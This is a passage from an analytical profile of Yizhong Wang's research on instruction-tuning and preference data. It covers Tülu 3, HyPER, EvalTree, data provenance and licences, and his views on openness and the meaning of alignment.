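Synthetic preference data generally did better than human data in this comparison, but the datasets also differed in their prompts, responses and size. AlpacaFarm allows a closer comparison because the same project produced both a human and a GPT-4 version. The human version averaged 56.2 and the GPT-4 version 56.9, but the GPT-4 version had twice as many examples, which might explain the small difference.

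### Tülu 3 and verifiable rewards

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) applied a longer recipe to Llama 3.1, at sizes up to 405 billion parameters. Wang had a smaller part in this version, which he describes as advising "a big team". The paper does not list him as a core contributor, but its contribution notes list him under instruction tuning, including training and data curation, as well as under mentorship and advising, so he did some of the work himself.

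The recipe starts with instruction tuning on about 940,000 prompts. Many of these come from a method derived from Self-Instruct, in which GPT-4o writes a problem from the point of view of a given persona, such as a machine learning researcher. A list of about 250,000 personas keeps the problems varied. The next stage is DPO. The team chose it over PPO because PPO did no better in their trial and took 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took four hours on one.

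They called the last stage reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It replaces the reward model with a program that checks answers. For a school maths problem, the program finds the last number in the response and compares it with the correct answer. For an instruction such as "your answer should contain exactly 3 paragraphs", it counts the paragraphs. A correct response earns 10 points and any other earns none, minus a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. PPO then trains the model to earn more points. Other researchers had used similar rewards for maths, and Lambert and colleagues extended them to instructions with checkable conditions and made them part of a general recipe.

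The table shows the eight-billion-parameter model after each stage, beside Meta's own post-trained version of the same Llama model.

| Test | Instruction tuning | After DPO | After verifiable rewards | Meta's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 | 83.4 |
| Harder maths (MATH) | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 | 42.5 |
| Checkable instructions (IFEval) | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 80.6 |
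| Safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 75.2 |
| Average of 12 scores | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 | 62.9 |

Most of the improvement came from DPO. Verifiable rewards added a little on the skills they targeted, but at 70 billion parameters the average stayed at 76.2. They helped more at 405 billion, where the MATH score rose from 59.9 to 67.3. Safety scores fell at both later stages in the two smaller models, though they stayed above those of Meta's versions.

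The team had also set aside a group of tests that it did not look at while developing the recipe. Tülu 3 scored lower than Meta's versions on these tests, with 34.2 against 36.4 at eight billion parameters and 47.2 against 51.3 at 70 billion. These results are a fairer check on Tülu 3 than the main ones, because the team had used the main tests to make its decisions. They may still favor Meta, which could have used some of the held-out tests in its own development.

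The problem was clearest with checkable instructions. IFEval covers 25 kinds of condition, and the team had generated training data for the same 25. When they tested the smallest model on 52 new conditions, such as putting an emoji at the end of every sentence, it scored 24.3, compared with 82.4 on IFEval. Meta's version had the same weakness, scoring 26.1 on the new conditions. In a separate experiment on the instruction-tuning stage, removing the character-based data lowered the IFEval score from 72.8 to 53.6 but made almost no difference on the new conditions (17.6 with the data and 18.0 without). The model had apparently learned those 25 kinds of condition from the data, but very little about following such instructions in general.

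### Sources and licences

ShareGPT had been the best single dataset in the first Tülu paper, and it made up about a third of the Tülu 2 mix. The Tülu 3 team replaced it with WildChat, another collection of real conversations. People had posted the ShareGPT conversations online without agreeing that anyone could train a model on them, and the team considered the dataset's legal position questionable.

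Many public datasets are compilations of others, so removing ShareGPT alone was not enough. Wang says he traced the sources and licences by hand. The team removed the part of UltraFeedback that came from ShareGPT and rejected another preference dataset, HelpSteer2, because its prompts also came from ShareGPT.

Wang says people can use the resulting instruction data "even commercially", but a company would also have to consider OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms, as with Alpaca, because GPT-4o wrote much of the new maths data and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote solutions to the coding problems. Wang also says that checking by hand cannot keep up with a large number of sources and begins to fail once people have transformed a dataset in many ways.

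### HyPER and human feedback

The Tülu 2.5 results did not settle whether people or models should supply preference judgments. Wang took up this question in *Hybrid Preferences* (2024), which introduced HyPER. He was joint first author with Lester James Miranda, another junior researcher at AI2 whom he was mentoring.

HyPER decides, for each pair of responses, whether a person or a model should choose the better one. Even 20 pairs can be divided in 2^20 ways, more than a million, which is too many to train a model on each and compare the results. HyPER instead uses a predictor to estimate how useful a given mix of human and model labels would be for training. It then looks for the mix with the best predicted result and assigns the pairs accordingly.

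Wang reports that, to his surprise, using human labels for every pair gave worse results than using GPT-4's labels for every pair. Choosing between human and GPT-4 labels for each pair improved performance on several preference datasets. Human labels were still better for some kinds of items, such as moderately complex requests. One plausible explanation is that people and models mostly agree about simple requests, while very complicated ones take more time and expertise than an ordinary annotator has.

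The result is evidence that a human label is not always the better training signal. When the Tülu 3 team built a new test by collecting four human judgments for each pair of responses, agreement between people about which response was better was only 67%. An automatic method that mostly used a Llama model as judge agreed with the human judgments 69.4% of the time. One person's choice is therefore a noisy guide to what people in general prefer, and a consistent model may well do better.

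It is much weaker evidence that people can leave oversight to models. In the Tülu 3 experiment, the researchers chose the automatic judge by checking it against human judgments, and could not otherwise have known which judge to trust. HyPER also measures success by how well the trained model performs, so its conclusions depend on whether the tests capture what people want. A judge that favours long answers could look good on a test with the same bias. Choosing the better of two ordinary responses is also a narrow task that does not involve deciding what a model should be allowed to do, or noticing harmful behaviour that neither the labels nor the tests cover.

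Wang thinks human experts are best used in a mixture of human and model feedback, especially on complex tasks where their time is expensive. That is reasonable, but the advantage he reports for people was on requests of moderate complexity, and experts may or may not keep it on harder ones.

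## Thesis, ByteDance, UT Austin and his public views

HyPER was the most recent of the four projects in Wang's dissertation, *Scalable Data Paradigms for Steering General-Purpose Language Models* (2025). The University of Washington's library gives an issue date of 1 August 2025 but labels the degree 2026. ProQuest, a dissertation database, also gives 2026. This may be because the university counts a degree finished in late summer towards the next academic year.

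### The dissertation

Wang's dissertation starts from the rising cost of the varied, high-quality data that post-training requires. He looks for ways of producing it that still work as the amount needed grows.

Each of the four parts addresses a difficulty that the others leave open. With SuperNI, Wang found that the effort of building a dataset should go into variety of tasks, and with Self-Instruct he got that variety from the model itself. Data from models contain errors, and HyPER addresses one version of that problem by identifying which preference judgments should come from people. The Tülu work examines how openly available instruction data, whether written by people or models, affect a model's abilities. This order is logical rather than chronological, since the first Tülu paper came out more than a year before HyPER.

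In his thesis abstract, Wang presents Self-Instruct as a demonstration of "model self-improvement". That is fair if improvement means becoming more useful rather than gaining new abilities. The low average scores of SuperNI and Self-Instruct in the first Tülu comparison weaken the thesis less than they might seem to, because Wang is defending ways of making data rather than those particular datasets.

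### Posts since the PhD

In April 2026, UT Austin's profile page for Wang described him as an "incoming Assistant Professor" of computer science. By June, UT Austin also listed him as an assistant professor among its language researchers. The June listing does not show that he had started, because the April profile also gave his title as "Assistant Professor" while describing him as incoming. Neither page gives a start date.

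Some profile aggregators list Wang as a research scientist at ByteDance Seed, the AI research group of the Chinese company that created TikTok. Such sites can confuse people who share a name. UT Austin does not mention the job, and his December 2024 CV is too old to confirm it or rule it out, so it remains unconfirmed. If the listing is right, he probably took the job after July 2025, when *Synthetic Data in the Era of LLMs* (2025), the website of a tutorial he co-taught, still listed him at the University of Washington.

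Wang had already done a lot of supervising before his Texas appointment. His CV lists 13 students and junior researchers whom he mentored or worked with closely early in their training. One was Yeganeh Kordi, the second author of Self-Instruct, who was an undergraduate at Tehran Polytechnic when they began working together and later started a PhD at Brown University. Another, Zeyu Liu, went on to a PhD at UT Austin.

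UT Austin lists his current interests as large language models, methods for training them, and their use in difficult fields such as scientific discovery. In his research statement, which was online by January 2025, Wang described a different long-term direction: systems that help people in the physical world. The web contains little data about physical interactions, and collecting more raises privacy and safety problems. He suggested using generative models to simulate interactions, and extending SuperNI's task format to cover sensor readings and robot actions.

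### Making data work less ad hoc

Wang wrote the statement in the final year of his PhD, and it is the fullest public account of his opinions. His main complaint is that developers' current data practices are "unscientific", by which he means secretive, expensive, legally doubtful and not based on any principle. Researchers have studied how to prune an existing dataset, but he thinks a more important question is where to add new data. In his view, developers usually decide this by intuition, personal interest or a few limited experiments.

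In July 2025, Wang co-taught a tutorial at the Association for Computational Linguistics meeting in Vienna that began from a similar complaint. Viswanathan, Yue and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Synthetic Data in the Era of Large Language Models* that most methods for generating synthetic data were "ad hoc" and that their inventors tended to "reinvent the wheel". Wang and the four other presenters wanted to give researchers a common foundation so that later work could be more rigorous.

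*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, March 2025) proposes one way to decide where to add data: find out exactly what a model is bad at and collect data for that. The paper points out that a single benchmark score hides large differences. On MATH, a set of competition problems, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini solved 75.1% of the problems about counting combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% of those that needed trigonometry to analyse geometric relationships. Wang is the second of four authors, after Zhiyuan Zeng, a PhD student he had worked with since September 2024.

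EvalTree sorts the questions in a benchmark into a tree of skills:

1. A language model reads each question and describes the skill it requires, leaving out the question's particular content.
2. A second model turns each description into a vector.
3. A clustering program puts similar vectors into groups, divides those groups into smaller ones, and continues until every question stands alone. At each division it tries several numbers of groups and keeps the number that separates the vectors most cleanly.
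4. Starting from the single questions and moving up, a language model writes a phrase that sums up the skills in each group.

A program then moves down the tree looking for groups on which the model's accuracy is significantly below a threshold the user has chosen. A low score is stronger evidence of a problem in a larger group. If the threshold is 60%, a model whose true accuracy is exactly 60% would get four or fewer of ten questions right about 17% of the time, so a score of four out of ten is weak evidence. The same model would get 40 or fewer of 100 right less than once in 10,000 attempts.

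The program reports a group only if all of its reasonably large subgroups also fall below the threshold. For example, a model might do badly on algebra overall because it fails at abstract algebra, even though it handles ordinary arithmetic operations well. If the program reported "algebra", a developer would collect a lot of useless data, so the program searches the subgroups for the narrower skill. It runs many statistical tests without correcting for their number, so some groups will look bad by chance. Zeng and colleagues leave users to allow for this when they choose the threshold.

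It is hard to check whether such a method works because nobody knows all of a real model's weaknesses. The team therefore invented test results for an imaginary model whose weaknesses they had chosen, and measured how well each method recovered them. They also checked whether real models did badly on new questions that tested the reported weaknesses. EvalTree did better than two earlier methods. One uses a language model to compare samples of failed and successful questions, and the other sorts questions into a flat list of skills.

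In both checks, a language model decided which questions tested which skill, a judgment much like the one used to build the tree. A third experiment is more convincing because it measured ordinary accuracy. The team generated training data aimed at the weaknesses EvalTree had found, and this improved accuracy on MATH by 2.5 times as much as data aimed at a general skill did. They also used the tree to expose odd rankings on the voting site Chatbot Arena.

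### Credit for the people behind the data

Wang objects to developers who take what people have shared on the web "without notifying and crediting them properly". He proposes research on keeping better records of where training data came from, which he did by hand for Tülu 3, and on tracing a model's output back to the data responsible for it. Tracing would let people find out how a developer had used their work and ideally get credit for it.

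Wang names two starting points for tracing: influence functions and watermarking. Influence functions estimate how much a model's output would change if a particular document had carried more or less weight in training. Retraining the model without the document would be more direct, but doing this for every document would take far too much computation, so influence functions approximate the effect from the finished model. Watermarking adds a faint pattern to a text or image that a program can detect later. He thinks neither is reliable enough yet, or practical at the scale of a large model.

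Even with a perfect version of the first method, someone would still have to decide how to divide credit among documents. If a thousand web pages explain the same fact, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each page gets an influence close to zero. Yet the model learned the fact from those pages and would not have learned it if they had all been missing. Measuring documents one at a time therefore cannot settle how to divide the credit. Wang says that responsible use of data will need work from law and policy as well as computer science, and he seems to be right in this case.

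Synthetic data make the difficulty worse. When GPT-3 generated the Self-Instruct task about counting the vowels in a word, it drew on the writing of many people whose contributions can't be traced. A developer who trains on that example is one step further from the original writers than one who trains on web pages. Wang mentions copyright as a risk of synthetic data, but he does not discuss how far Self-Instruct, his best-known method, adds to the problem he wants to solve.

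### Openness and misuse

Most large models come from companies that, in Wang's words, have "little incentive to cast a scientific light on their products". He argues that this makes it hard for researchers, policymakers and the public to judge whether a model works well, is safe, respects privacy and is legal.

These judgments require different kinds of access. Anyone can test how a closed model behaves by sending it requests, as Wang's team did with ChatGPT and GPT-4 for the first Tülu paper. Finding out how a model works inside requires its weights. Wang's example is a 2024 study of his own that explained how models find facts in long texts by identifying the attention heads responsible (components that carry information from one part of a text to another). To learn whether a developer trained on a particular person's writing, an outsider generally needs the training data. The case for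 openness is therefore strongest on legal and scientific questions and weaker on safety, where outside testing can reveal a fair amount without any release.

Releasing weights also carries risks that Wang does not discuss in the statement. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a 2023 report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues wrote that once a model's weights are public, anyone can remove its safeguards or train it further for a harmful purpose, and the developer cannot withdraw them. They accepted that openness had served software well, but argued that for some highly capable models the risks might come to outweigh the benefits.

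AI2's results support one step of this argument. In the Tülu 2.5 experiments, training on Chatbot Arena votes unintentionally made a model much less safe, and someone trying to do that could presumably go further. But this is not much of a reason to regret Tülu. Meta had already released the weights of the Llama models it was built on, so a person with bad intentions could have started from those.

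The objection becomes more serious as open models improve, and Wang wants them to improve. He says AI2's models already match or beat proprietary ones of the same size. If an open model could give real help with a cyberattack, releasing it for researchers to study would give attackers the same access.

There is less conflict over data and documentation. A developer could publish a full account of its training sources and keep the weights private, which would answer many of Wang's legal questions. Some caution would still be necessary, since the data might contain dangerous technical material. Seger and colleagues also suggested giving selected researchers and auditors access to a model without releasing it to everyone. That could deal with much of the inspection problem, but Wang also wants people outside the large companies to be able to reproduce models and build on them, and private access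 for auditors would not help a student who wants to train one.

### Supervision and the meaning of "alignment"

Wang expects models to become "harder to supervise" as they grow stronger, partly because human annotators make mistakes and have biases. He thinks synthetic data will matter more as models overtake human experts, both for self-improving models and for weak-to-strong alignment, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. He acknowledges that synthetic data contain errors and biases, and lists model collapse among the risks. The evidence on collapse is mixed. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports no decline from training on rephrased text, but some signs of collapse from mixtures that included newly generated, textbook-style material.

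In the statement, Wang treats supervision mostly as a question of where to get data. This is useful when someone can eventually check the answer, as with a maths problem. It is less useful when a model produces something like a long plan that neither a person nor another model can properly evaluate. Choosing the better annotator for each item does not solve that problem, because there may be no good annotator.

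This difference also affects how to read the titles of his papers. The Self-Instruct paper's full title includes "Aligning Language Models with Self-Generated Instructions", and Wang describes post-training as a way to align models "with human intents". He means getting a model to do what users ask, in the way they prefer. He sometimes uses "alignment" even more narrowly. According to his CV, he spoke to Princeton University's AI Alignment Group in April 2024, but his subject was "temporal alignment", which concerns questions whose answers change over time, such as who holds a public office.

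In discussions of AI risk, alignment often has the broader meaning of ensuring that a very capable system does not pursue goals its developers never intended or escape human control. Work on the narrower kind can help with this, since developers use instruction tuning and preference data to teach models to refuse harmful requests. But a model that follows instructions well may also follow harmful ones. Good results on familiar tests are also limited evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere, and Tülu 3's trouble with unfamiliar kinds of condition is a mild example of this.

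Wang says in the statement that he wants AI to be safe and beneficial to everyone. He does not discuss catastrophic risk or whether developers should pause there, and he mentions policy only in connection with the sources of training data. The statement is a plan for research on data, so these omissions are not evidence of his position on either question.
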